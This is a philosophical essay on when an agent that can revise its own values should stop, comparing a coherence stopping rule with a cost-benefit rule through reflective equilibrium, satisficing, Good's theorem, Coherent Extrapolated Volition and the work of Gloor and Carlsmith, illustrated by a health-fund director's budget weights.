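# When a Reflective Agent Should Stop Revising Its Values: Coherence, Cost and Computational Limits

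## The two stopping rules and the ideas behind them

An agent (a person, committee or machine) that can examine and revise its own values needs a way to decide when to stop revising and act. One rule, from moral philosophy, is to stop when the values fit together and more reflection would not change them. Another, from economics and decision theory, is to stop when the likely benefit of more reflection is too small to justify the time and other resources it would take.

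For example, the director of a regional health fund might have 10 million euros to spend this year. She wants to save as many lives as possible, but she also wants to help the people who are worst off, most of whom live in remote villages where each life costs more to save. On Monday she puts 80 per cent of the weight on saving the most lives. After thinking through some cases, she sees that this would close every village clinic, dislikes the result and moves to 70 per cent. On Tuesday she considers another case and moves to 65. The budget is due soon, and the fund pays for nothing while she works on the weights.

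### The rules in symbols

Write $v_t$ for the director's values after $t$ rounds of reflection. In the simplest version $v_t$ is a single number $w_t$, the weight on saving the most lives. A refinement step is one round of reflection, in which an agent may change its values or draw finer distinctions among its options. Formally it is a map $R$ from one set of values to the next:

$$v_{t+1} = R(v_t)$$

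The director's map is $R(w) = 0.5w + 0.3$, which gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, 0.625 and so on. If she instead draws a finer distinction, such as splitting "fund village care" into "build clinics" and "send nurses by car", $v_t$ has to include her list of options as well as the weight.

Under the **coherence rule**, the agent stops at the first $t$ at which $v_t$ is self-consistent and $R(v_t) = v_t$, meaning that another refinement step would leave the values unchanged. A set of values that $R$ leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. The director's fixed point is 0.6, but she never reaches it because each round only halves the remaining distance, so in practice she needs a tolerance. If she ignores changes smaller than one percentage point, she can stop after four rounds, at 0.6125. But unless she can work out in advance what $R$ will do, she has to run a fifth round to learn that four were enough.

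**The cost rule:** let $V_t$ be the value of the best option that the agent can see after $t$ rounds, let $c$ be the cost of a round, and let

$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1} - V_t \mid \text{what the agent knows at } t]$$

be the marginal gain, the expected improvement in that best option from one more refinement step. Stop at the first $t$ at which $\Delta_t \le c$. Suppose the director expects successive rounds to improve her budget by the equivalent of 80,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 euros, and each round costs 30,000. She runs two rounds, comes out 60,000 ahead and stops, whether or not her weights have settled.

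London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that this policy is optimal when every round costs the same and returns vanish, meaning that each expected gain is smaller than the one before and the gains shrink towards zero. (Their formula runs one more round when gain and cost are equal, while their verbal statement stops there. The choice makes no difference, because the expected net gain of that round is zero.) Without the condition on returns, a rule that looks only one round ahead can stop too early. If the director expected 20,000 from the next round and 100,000 from the one after it, the rule would stop her at once, and she would miss a net gain of 60,000.

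$V_{t+1}$ and $V_t$ in $\Delta_t$ may come from different values, so London and Mohseni relate them by assuming that an agent's present valuation of an option equals the valuation it expects to have after reflection. Under this assumption, she can expect to learn something about village clinics, but she can't expect to rate them higher on average than she does now.

Both rules need a baseline, and the obvious one is a fixed budget, which means choosing a number $N$ in advance and stopping after $N$ rounds regardless of the results. With $N = 3$, the director stops at 0.625. She only has to count rounds; she doesn't have to know whether her values are consistent or guess what another round would bring. A fixed budget will waste rounds on easy problems and stop too early on hard ones. A more sophisticated rule is better only if the benefit of reducing those two mistakes outweighs the effort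 of its own checks. For a fair comparison, the fixed budget should have the same average number of rounds as the other rule, since otherwise a rule could look better merely because it allows more reflection.

### Three meanings of "self-consistent"

People use "self-consistent" for at least three properties, and an agent can have one without another.

*No contradiction* means that the values never require two incompatible things. A weight of 0.8 passes this test because it ranks every possible budget and never places one budget both above and below another. Norman Daniels, in his version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, calls this "a weak requirement". He reserves "coherence" for a stronger condition, in which some beliefs also support or explain others.

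Values $v$ are a *fixed point* when $R(v) = v$. The director's 0.8 contains no contradiction, but it is not a fixed point, since one more round takes her to 0.7. Her deputy's values are a fixed point of his review even though they contain a contradiction. He holds that the fund should always choose the programme with the lowest cost per life, and also that it should never close a village's only clinic. His yearly review misses the contradiction because it tests these principles only against the previous year's decisions. The two didn't clash last year, so he left them unchanged, and he will keep doing so until a village's only clinic turns out to be the expensive option.

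*Self-endorsement* means that, judged by the agent's current values, keeping them is at least as good as switching to any available alternative. In symbols, $U_v(\text{keep } v) \ge U_v(\text{switch to } v')$ for every alternative $v'$ open to the agent, where $U_v$ measures how good something is according to $v$. The director may well meet this condition at a weight of 0.8, since by that weight a future self with a weight of 0.7 would divide the money slightly wrongly. The next case would still lead her to change her weight. Many other weights would meet the condition in the same way, so self-endorsement alone doesn't single one out.

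It can also fail at a fixed point. Suppose a director puts all the weight on saving lives, and no case ever changes her mind. She learns that the regional government will halve the fund unless she sincerely cares about the villages, and that the government is good at spotting pretence. Halving the fund would mean fewer lives saved, so by her own standard she ought to change her values. But a review that only compares principles with cases would not reveal this.

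The coherence rule requires freedom from contradiction and a fixed point. It does not require self-endorsement.

### Reflective equilibrium

The coherence rule comes from reflective equilibrium, a method in philosophy. According to *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025), Nelson Goodman proposed the method in 1954 and John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Writing about logic in *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman asked how anyone justifies a deduction, and answered that we show that it conforms to the general rules of deductive inference. The rules are in turn justified by the inferences that people accept. We amend a rule if it produces an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend.

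Rawls applied the same back-and-forth to morality. The reasoner begins with considered judgements, those made by someone who is reasonably well informed and not frightened or upset, and who has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would account for these judgements, and where a principle conflicts with a judgement, she adjusts one or the other. She reaches reflective equilibrium when her judgements and principles fit one another.

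The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a narrow and a wide form of the method in detail. In narrow reflective equilibrium, the reasoner finds principles that match her initial judgements and makes only minor changes to those judgements. The director would reach it if she found a weight that reproduced nearly all her verdicts about clinics and revised the few exceptions. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also has to consider rival principles, such as a guaranteed minimum of care for everybody, along with the arguments for and against them and any relevant economics or psychology. She may give up any of her initial judgements as a result.

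In the notation above, these are fixed points of different maps. A narrow $R$ takes in only the agent's own judgements and the principles that fit them, while a wide $R$ takes in every relevant argument. Values can be a fixed point of the narrow map and still change a lot under the wide one, so "further reflection would change nothing" has no definite meaning until we specify which kind of reflection. Rawls endorsed the wide form but doubted that anyone could reach it. He settled for comparing his theory with a few familiar alternatives, which he thought moved him closer to the ideal. A bounded agent (one with limited time, memory and computing power) faces the same difficulty whenever it applies the coherence rule to the wide map.

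Rawls's phrase "provisional fixed points" could cause confusion here. He uses it for single firm convictions, such as the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust, which the reasoner holds steady while she adjusts the rest. He does not mean a whole set of values that a refinement step leaves unchanged. Daniels comes closer to that idea when he describes the optimal equilibrium as one whose parts we are "un-inclined to revise any further".

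Other philosophers define the endpoint differently. Baumberger and Brun require more than agreement among commitments and theories. The position must also strike a stable balance between the reasoner's initial commitments and her goals for inquiry, and enough of her final commitments must have some credibility of their own. Finnur Dellsén, whose paper Brun and colleagues summarise, defines equilibrium without mentioning a process of revision. On his account, an agent is in equilibrium when its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and everything it accepts follows from the comprehensive theory that those degrees of belief best support. One could in principle check this from the agent's present beliefs, without using $R$. Michael Schmidt, in the same collection, gives a less demanding, minimal definition, on which the reasoner must find the most plausible system of beliefs *given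 possible constraints on time and resources*. That clause builds some of the concern behind the cost rule into the method. Philosophers also dispute whether equilibrium in any of these forms deserves trust, since people who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria.

### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon came to the question of stopping through a study of how a budget was divided. In 1934–5 he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, but they kept quarrelling over how to split the money between maintenance and supervising play. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money until the last dollar did equal good in both uses. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978)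 recalled concluding that they didn't because "intellectually, they couldn't". Nobody could measure how spending related to results, and the two men had incompatible ideas of what a playground was.

Simon proposed his alternative in 1955 in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which described an agent that sets an aspiration level, examines options one after another and takes the first that meets it. He later called this satisficing. In symbols, the agent stops at the first $t$ at which $V_t \ge a$, where $a$ is the aspiration level. This level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

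Simon also covered the case where an agent has several values and no common scale for them. Each value gets its own threshold, and an option is acceptable if it meets all of them. The health director could decide to accept any budget that saves at least 400 lives and keeps a nurse within an hour of every village. She could then stop without settling on a weight. Neither the coherence rule nor the cost rule, as stated above for her case, would allow this.

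Satisficing resembles a rough version of the cost rule, but it is also a rival to it, because the two assume different things about what a bounded agent can estimate. Simon partly encouraged the comparison. He accepted that search theory can balance the cost of looking further against its marginal return, as George Stigler did in 1961 for somebody buying a used car. He had also worked out an optimal rule of this kind for somebody selling a house, who should accept any offer that beats what she can expect by waiting. But to calculate that figure she needs virtually complete information about the probabilities of future offers, and Simon's central argument was that real agents generally don't have it. His satisficing seller instead starts with a high asking price, watches what offers come in and adjusts. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than 60 years of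 work and found that the better approach depends on the setting. Satisficing typically does worse than optimizing under risk, where the probabilities are known, and can do very well under uncertainty, where they are not.

### Good's theorem

The gain side of the cost rule is modeled on a result about evidence. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a note on why anyone should prefer acting on more evidence to acting on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book.

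Good's theorem holds that free information never lowers expected utility for an agent with coherent preferences. Let $f(j,k)$ be the utility of act $j$ when an observation has result $k$, weighted by the probability of that result. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing the best act given the result. The right side is the expected utility of choosing one act now. Picking separately for each result can't do worse than picking once, because the agent could pick the same act every time. The two sides are equal only if some single act is best whatever the result.

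Suppose the health director must choose between vaccines and village clinics, and there is an even chance of an outbreak. Vaccines save 100 lives in an outbreak and 20 otherwise. Clinics save 50 either way. If she chooses now, she chooses vaccines and expects to save 60 lives. With a free and perfectly reliable forecast, she would buy vaccines before an outbreak and clinics otherwise, and expect to save 75. If clinics saved only 10 lives, she would buy vaccines with or without an outbreak, so the forecast would be worth nothing to her.

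London and Mohseni list several conditions for the theorem, including that the agent's acts do not alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. The theorem can fail when other people respond to the agent's having become informed. It also concerns facts about the world and takes the agent's values as settled, though London and Mohseni prove a counterpart for refining values. Finally, the theorem gives no reason to stop reflecting. If the returns to reflection vanish only in the limit, $\Delta_t$ stays above zero forever, so the cost rule gives the agent a reason to stop only if reflection has a positive cost $c$.

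### Stopping and locking in

An agent that stops reflecting acts on $v_t$ but can still apply $R$ again, whereas an agent that locks in its values gives up that ability, so its values stay at $v_t$. The director stops if she submits this year's budget at 0.6125 and goes back to her other work. She locks in her values if she persuades the government to write 0.6125 into a statute that no later director can amend.

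Both rules allow the agent to resume revising her values after she stops. Under the cost rule, she should start again whenever $\Delta_t$ exceeds $c$, for instance because a flood has raised new questions about the villages or because she has hired an assistant who lowers the cost of each round. Under the coherence rule, she would start again if $R$ itself changed. $R$ depends on the cases and arguments the agent is considering, so values that are a fixed point for this year's cases may not be one for next year's. Daniels likewise writes that there need be no assurance that a reflective equilibrium is stable, and that "we may modify it as new elements arise in our thinking".

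An agent's motive for locking in its values comes from self-endorsement. If the director judges by her present weight that any other weight would misspend the money, then by the same standard her own future reflection is a risk that a statute would protect against. She could reason this way at 0.8 on Monday morning, before any reflection, when neither rule would have required her to stop.

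## Philosophical arguments about stopping at coherence

Defenders of the coherence rule start from the idea that a conflict among one's values is a reason to revise them. This gives them a better argument than that of a director who wants her chosen weight written into a statute on Monday morning. She can say only that her present values meet their own standards.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) describes two people who don't need anyone else's standards to see that something has gone wrong. Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She pays a little for each swap, so she can end up with the ticket she began with and less money. Giovanni thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant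 child, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. To be consistent, he has to give up at least one of these opinions.

An agent that finds no such conflict has lost this reason to revise, but it might have others. It may not have considered every relevant fact and argument, which is why the coherence rule also requires a fixed point. If $R$ takes them all in and still returns $v$, considering them again won't change $v$. The agent's values may also fail to match a moral truth. Moral realists believe that such truths hold whatever anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny this, so for them no outside standard remains once the values are consistent and fully informed.

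Carlsmith calls a popular version of this view idealizing subjectivism. In this version, something is valuable relative to an agent if, and because, the agent would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization, such as gaining full information. These attitudes are the agent's idealized values. Part of the appeal is that an agent with full information has, in Carlsmith's words, "everything that the world can give you", and the rest is up to the agent.

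This argument supports stopping at the end of an ideal process, and the director at 0.6125 is far from completing such a process. She knows only that the cases she happened to think of have nearly stopped changing her mind. The argument also leaves open how strong a reason to revise a conflict provides. Carlsmith asks why consistency should have the power to eliminate other values when it could be one value among many. He thinks there is an answer but doesn't give it. Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, suspects that a person can defensibly reject the standard axioms of rational preference even after understanding them perfectly. Such a person could find a conflict between two values, decide that both matter more to her than consistency does, and stop revising.

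### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) used coherence to propose what a superintelligent AI should do. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is A but his *volition* is B, since he would choose B if he knew the facts. The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition in this way, working out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act where the extrapolated wishes agree.

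Yudkowsky uses three admittedly ad hoc terms to describe how firm an extrapolation is. *Spread* is unpredictability in the result. For example, Fred may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He would readily agree with a short-distance result once he heard the explanation, would need a long education before a medium-distance result seemed obvious, and would find a long-distance result incomprehensible.

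Coherence in this proposal is mainly a relation between people: strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that have little muddle or spread on the point in question, without strong disagreement from others. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity could therefore prevail over a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Muddle is closer to what the coherence rule checks within a single agent. The rule has no counterpart to distance. It treats a fixed point that the director reaches after ten thousand rounds, and would have found unintelligible at the start, the same as one she reaches after four.

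In Yudkowsky's scheme, by contrast, distance and spread weaken an instruction to act much faster than they weaken a warning. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake for reasons nobody alive today can understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. When spread and muddle get too high, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. A lack of coherence therefore stops the AI from acting, whereas under the coherence rule it would keep the agent reflecting.

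Before publishing, Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules for turning agreement into influence. He decided that they belonged in a description of a pleasant future and might not belong in the AI's initial program. That program is meant to determine what people want, and they may want it replaced.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, keeps the same structure. The AI does what people would want if they knew everything it knew and could consider all the arguments, but only to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips and still disagree about much else. Stuart Armstrong, in the post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, argued that coherence and extrapolation are in tension, because the further we extrapolate people, the harder it is to find agreement among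 them. A commenter suggested finding humanity's coherent volition first and then extrapolating it. The order could matter for one person too. If the director reconciles her principles before she learns how the villages live, she may give up one that the facts would have supported.

### Coherent values can be bad ones

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that coherence among beliefs supports them only if some of them are credible to begin with. A firm moral conviction, he wrote, has "a status no better than fiction", and he asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another. In an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath point out that someone could start from the considered judgement that morality requires killing people at random. Nothing in the standard method would exclude that judgement.

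Peter Singer thought that many of our moral judgements derive from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that groups once needed to survive. He later added an argument from evolution. People react more emotionally to pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than to otherwise similar cases in which nobody has to touch the victim. Singer's explanation is that our ancestors could kill by hand for millions of years, while trolleys are recent, and he sees no moral importance in that difference. On his view, a person could make such judgements agree perfectly with her principles and still have only a well-organised set of reactions left over from evolution.

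Carl Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006) answers two readings of Brandt's objection. If Brandt means that believing a moral claim is no evidence for it, Knight disagrees, because we can't rule out that moral truth depends on what people believe once they have cleared away distortions, or that reflection leads towards it. A considered belief therefore has at least a small advantage over a claim nobody holds. If Brandt means that belief is too little evidence, Knight replies that a small advantage can be decisive when there is no opposing evidence, and that no observation shows us what is right or wrong. This is weak support for stopping at coherence, because the advantage can't be larger than the credence we give to those views about moral truth, and the random killer's judgement seems to have it as much as anyone else's.

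Knight's reply to the charge of prejudice is better. He requires the reasoner to compare her beliefs with all available rivals, find out how and why other people's views differ, and seek out experiences, including non-philosophical ones, that offset her background. A white middle-class man, for example, might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women. A reasoner who does all this is likely to notice if she holds a judgement merely because of an outdated view of religion or sex. Singer's evolutionary explanation can also be one of the theories she uses to revise her judgement about the footbridge. Knight concedes that some prejudices would survive this process, but he thinks every other method of justification has the same limit.

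These replies defend wide reflective equilibrium, but they make it very demanding to reach. A director who has checked the weight she uses against last year's decisions has done almost nothing that Knight asks for. Knight accepts that people short of time may have to compare two or three theories and skip most of the experiences, so his answer to Singer doesn't defend the kind of coherence a bounded agent is likely to reach.

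Anti-realists also need to explain what "bad" means here. Carlsmith accepts that idealizing subjectivism must allow for some perfectly coherent agents that want to maximize suffering and make no mistake by their own standards. On this view, other people can fight such an agent, but they can't fault it for having stopped revising its values too soon.

### Several equilibria, or none

Rawls allowed that one person might have several equilibria, and that which one she reaches might depend on her initial judgements or the course of her reflection. D. W. Haslett argued that if two principles conflict, coherence requires the reasoner to drop one but doesn't determine which. David Copp added that a person's equilibrium can change while the facts stay the same, which makes it an odd standard of justification.

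Gloor mentions a model in which the order of arguments could matter because a person becomes more attached to her principles whenever she reaches an equilibrium. Suppose the director starts at a weight of 0.7 and has two memos to read, one arguing for 0.5 and the other for 0.9. She moves halfway towards the weight in the first memo she reads. She is then more attached to her view, so she moves only a tenth of the way towards the weight in the second. If she reads the memo for 0.5 first, she goes to 0.6 and then 0.63. In the other order, she goes to 0.8 and then 0.77. If there is nothing more to read, she will stay at the weight she has reached, even though the memos are the same in both cases.

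She might also never settle. If each review makes her regret whatever she neglected last time, her map could be $R(w) = 1.2 - w$, which would move her back and forth between 0.8 and 0.4 if she started at either value. This map has a fixed point at 0.6, but she won't reach it unless she starts there. Simulation and experiment can help show how often agents end up in such situations, and experimenters have found order effects even among professional philosophers.

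T. M. Scanlon's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, is that the reasoner should find where two equilibria diverged and ask whether she would now revise any of the decisions that led to either one. If she would revise none of them, the two views are equally justified, which he regards as pluralism and no threat to objectivity. Knight imagines two internally coherent packages of judgements, principles and background theories that contradict each other, with no relevant evidence outside them. Coherence can't decide between them. According to Knight, the agent's actual belief in one of them decides the matter, and no method could arbitrate without relying on somebody's judgement. Yudkowsky says that if his AI found several self-consistent endpoints, each best by its own criterion, his response would be "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up in a nice place to live.

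So it can be reasonable to stop at one equilibrium among several. But the director at 0.63 should claim less for her number once she knows that it depends on which memo she opened first. Gloor imagines testing for this with copies of oneself that meet the same philosophers in a different order. The director could approximate that test by giving the memos to two deputies in opposite orders. None of these replies helps the director who moves between 0.8 and 0.4. She will never meet the coherence rule's condition for stopping, so she needs a fixed budget or the cost rule.

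### The next argument

Wei Dai raised another problem in a comment on Gloor's essay. He is confused about consciousness and other topics that seem highly relevant to morality, and future technology may let him think of many new arguments. He asks why he wouldn't abandon whatever he decides today if he later heard a persuasive argument against it. The only safeguard he can think of is to hard-code an idea or block himself from hearing objections, and he considers that dangerous.

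Gloor answers that a conviction is much weaker than hard-coding. He sees it as little more than great confidence that one won't change one's mind, and a concern not to change it for reasons one wouldn't endorse. People with convictions will occasionally be wrong in predicting that they won't change their minds. If they are wrong too often, they have a calibration problem, meaning that their confidence doesn't match how often they are right.

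This makes the coherence rule easier to use. Nobody can check that $R(v) = v$ for arguments that don't exist yet, but a forecast that $v$ will survive them can be right or wrong. Suppose the director says each year that she is 90 per cent sure nothing in the next twelve months will move her weight by more than five points. Over ten years, about one of these forecasts should fail. If five fail, she has been settling too early. The feedback is slow, and ten years without a large change are weak evidence of what she would think after a much larger increase in knowledge. Gloor would defer judgement on consciousness but is more willing to settle how far to live for others, because that choice is urgent and he doesn't expect it to depend much on future discoveries.

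Dai's objection also seems to assume that an agent moved by an argument has improved. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows that it would convert her too has to decide whether it would teach her something or brainwash her. A rule against influences that work regardless of their content would exclude a pattern of pixels that can convince people of anything. But it would also exclude people's attachment to their home towns, which grows whatever the town is like, and it may allow some harmful ideas that work because of their content. Without a criterion for good persuasion, the fact that some future argument would change an agent's values doesn't show that the agent ought to keep looking for it.

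### The dogmatist

Someone who holds a single principle and refuses to consider cases against it passes the self-endorsement test immediately, since any change would be a loss by that principle. Carlsmith similarly argues that self-ratification is too easy a test for procedures for reflecting. If he can brainwash you into wanting only paperclips, he can probably also make you regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

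The coherence rule offers an answer because it doesn't rely on self-endorsement. If hearing the cases would change the dogmatist's mind, his values are not a fixed point of the wide map, whether or not he agrees to listen. But he can reject the wide map. He recognises only reviews that consult his principle, and under those he is already at a fixed point. Carlsmith considers people like this, whose preferred way of reflecting would lock in their values early and leave them permanently ignorant. Replying that they wouldn't want to reflect that way if they were better informed appeals to another idealized version of them, and we would have to say which one and why it has authority.

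Many dogmatists are less coherent than they look. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred insists that the diamond is in box A and refuses to consider box B or discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant on finding box A empty. Yudkowsky considers Fred muddled, since he wants the diamond but his stubbornness about the box makes it harder to get. A dogmatist who would be dismayed to learn what following his principle does to people is in a similar position.

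Gloor thinks people have a better case for forming a conviction early if they could pass an ideological Turing test, which means explaining a rival position so well that its supporters would take them for one of their own. This check is practical because a bounded agent can attempt it and other people can grade it without relying on the agent's approval of itself. It detects ignorance but not stubbornness. If a dogmatist understands his opponents, feels no dismay at any consequence of his views, and really would keep those views given the wide map, then his values are coherent in every sense the rule requires, and an anti-realist has no remaining objection to his stopping.

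### Gloor on when to form convictions

Gloor writes as an anti-realist but thinks that people can still be wrong about what to value, because they can be wrong about their idealized values, those they would hold if they were "perfectly wise and informed". To make this more concrete, he imagines a reflection procedure, which consists of an environment and a strategy for using it. His favourite environment is somewhere comfortable, perhaps a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser that knows every school of philosophy and tries to stay neutral. The person reflecting can talk to simulated philosophers, find out what it is like to grow up in another social class, and send out copies of herself to have experiences and report back. At the end she, or a copy she trusts, gives the adviser a precise specification of her values.

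The strategies range from *conservative* to *open-minded*. A person with a conservative strategy has some convictions, which is Gloor's term for opinions she guards against change. At the extreme, she has made up her mind about everything and gains nothing from more reflection. A person with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible without favouring any view, and puts off forming convictions. Her strategy has to become more conservative as she gets closer to an answer, because the procedure has to produce one.

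If moral realism were true, it would be obvious when to make this change. She should form convictions once she knows enough to see the correct answers. Much the same would hold for an anti-realist whose idealized values were already there to discover, so that every run of the procedure gave the same result. Gloor thinks this is only partly true of people. "Doing good impartially" can be made precise in several defensible ways, especially in population ethics, which asks questions such as whether it is good to create additional happy people. More time and information may not make one of them stand out. He writes that, for all we know, many people would keep worrying that they were reasoning about morality in the wrong way, because they would have to make judgement calls at every step. Open-minded reflection may then never end, because the person keeps learning about her options without learning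 anything that settles which to choose.

Suppose the director can't decide between 0.4 and 0.8, and no argument changes this. Her values don't contradict each other, since being undecided is not the same as holding both views, and another round would leave them unchanged. The coherence rule therefore tells her to stop, even though she still has no budget. Gloor calls values *under-defined* when nothing about a person's beliefs and psychology picks out a unique set of values as hers. He doesn't object to this if she accepts it knowingly, but he sees a problem if she would have reflected differently had she realised it could happen.

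Gloor also argues that there is no ideal moment for forming convictions, partly because a person has to make judgement calls before she begins reflecting. If she reflects alone, loneliness may distort her views, and if she brings her family, sympathy for them may do the same. She has to decide whether she would trust a cognitively enhanced version of herself. The calm of the place could also affect her, because the outside world is on pause and people often commit themselves to a cause when they see urgent suffering. Gloor suggests that if she is qualified to settle these matters in advance, she may also be qualified to settle some moral questions.

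His other reason is that the procedure is risky. She might ask for an experiment on pleasure and spend centuries in it, fall for an argument that exploits a quirk of the human mind, or lock in values on impulse just to be finished. Deferring to the procedure is also a commitment, and people have more experience with the basic questions of ethics than with designing thought experiments in virtual reality, so they can reasonably trust their moral intuitions more than the procedure.

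Gloor thinks that people should keep deferring if they suspect that their picture of the options is badly incomplete, but not merely because other people have different intuitions or because they have never practised forming their own views. Nor, in his view, should they settle early because they believe that a rational agent must have an exact utility function. He says that trying to clarify one's values now is worthwhile if the information gained outweighs the opportunity cost, which is close to the cost rule.

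His argument about judgement calls shows that people have to form some convictions early, but not that they may form all of them early. Deciding to read both sides of a debate commits a person to much less than deciding the debate. The comparison of risks is hard to assess because nobody has run a procedure like the one he describes. The claim that open-minded reflection may never end is about human psychology, and his main evidence for it is that sophisticated reasoners continue to disagree about topics like population ethics. This disagreement is better evidence that different people would finish in different places than that one person would never finish.

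Even so, the spectrum creates a difficulty for the coherence rule, because when an agent may stop revising depends on her temperament as well as her reasons. Of two directors with the same evidence, the rule could require one to stop and the other to continue, because the first guards her opinions and is already at a fixed point, while the second doesn't and may never reach one.

### Carlsmith on idealizations that diverge

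Carlsmith asks which idealized version of a person should have authority over her, and concludes that "you must actively create yourself." Gloor quotes this conclusion and agrees.

Joe Carlsmith imagines giving himself full information, which would take a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world filled with light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something the present Joe has no concept of, which galaxy Joe says is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Joe could create this world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Joe knows that he would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but also that he would agree with a brainwasher after being successfully brainwashed. In Yudkowsky's terms, galaxy Joe's preference is a long-distance volition, and Carlsmith doubts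 that there is a fact about whether galaxy Joe is right relative to the present Joe.

One could try to identify the right procedure without consulting the person's own attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, but people who eventually learn everything may still end up with different values depending on what they learned first. Full information also doesn't settle how much weight to give a simple theory against a strong intuition. Another option is to use the procedure the person actually favours, but she may be torn about which one that is, and she could not be wrong about it. It would also be strange if her opinions about procedures could overrule everything else she cared about, since she might reasonably reject a procedure because it would make her give up something she cherishes. The remaining option is the procedure she would favour after idealization, which Carlsmith compares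 to choosing the best voting system by a vote held under the best voting system.

He also finds no natural place to stop checking. Suppose what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. Why not a hundred copies, or a billion years? Any procedure he specifies might contain mistakes that a longer one would remove.

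Carlsmith argues that this regress arises for someone who wants a process whose output *constitutes* what is valuable, but not for someone looking for a process that she can run and that is better than her present judgement. This distinction matters for a bounded agent. A commenter on his essay suggests moving in small steps, each of which approves the next, and Carlsmith calls this reasonable. The commenter expects this approach to help with the most obvious faults and then quickly become less useful, leaving hard questions about which idealization is best.

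Ways of reflecting that diverge may still agree on a good deal. Carlsmith is confident that none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he would be making a mistake to do so now. Similarly, if every way of reflecting that the director takes seriously puts her weight between 0.55 and 0.8, she can rule out 0.1 without waiting for them to converge, and then ask whether the remaining range affects this year's budget.

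If different procedures for reflection would lead an agent to different values, Carlsmith thinks she has to choose, and she can't treat the choice as discovering something already settled. He would say this even if all the procedures converged. When a friend was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend is free to reject that self. On this view, even a unique fixed point is only a fact about what would happen to a person under certain conditions, and she still has to decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. Until somebody does, it is hard to say what would make one moment for choosing better than another.

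### What an equilibrium is evidence of

Some realists, including David Brink and more tentatively Norman Daniels, hold that reflective equilibrium can provide evidence of objective moral truth. Knight suggests, more cautiously, that a realist can take the process to justify beliefs without guaranteeing their truth. Any belief in the equilibrium may be false, but it is reasonable to hold it while no alternative is more plausible. This also answers Copp, since a person's justified beliefs can change even if the truth doesn't.

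A realist should therefore be reluctant to stop merely because her own values have settled, since where other people's values settled is also evidence. Gloor argues that any moral realism with practical consequences predicts that philosophically sophisticated reasoners would converge under ideal conditions. Suppose the director settles on a weight of 0.6, and an equally careful colleague in the next region, facing the same circumstances, settles on 0.3. If there is one correct weight, at least one of them is wrong, and both have a reason to keep reflecting. An anti-realist can treat them like the two athletes in Gloor's comparison, one training for marathons and the other for sprints. Both athletes are pursuing athletic fitness, and neither has to give up a training plan on learning about the other's.

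Rawls tried to stay neutral about whether there are objective moral truths, and described reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose them. On that description, the director's 0.6 is evidence about her own sense of justice, whether or not it is also evidence of anything else.

For an idealizing subjectivist, the ideal equilibrium makes things valuable relative to the agent, so it isn't evidence of any further truth about value. The equilibrium a tired director actually reaches is only evidence of what she would think under better conditions, and it can mislead her about that just as it can mislead a realist about moral truth. The anti-realist argument for coherence, that no outside standard remains to be met, is therefore of little use to a bounded agent, because her idealized values are a standard that her present values can fail to meet. If those idealized values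 are themselves under-defined, her equilibrium shows only the result of one acceptable way of reflecting.

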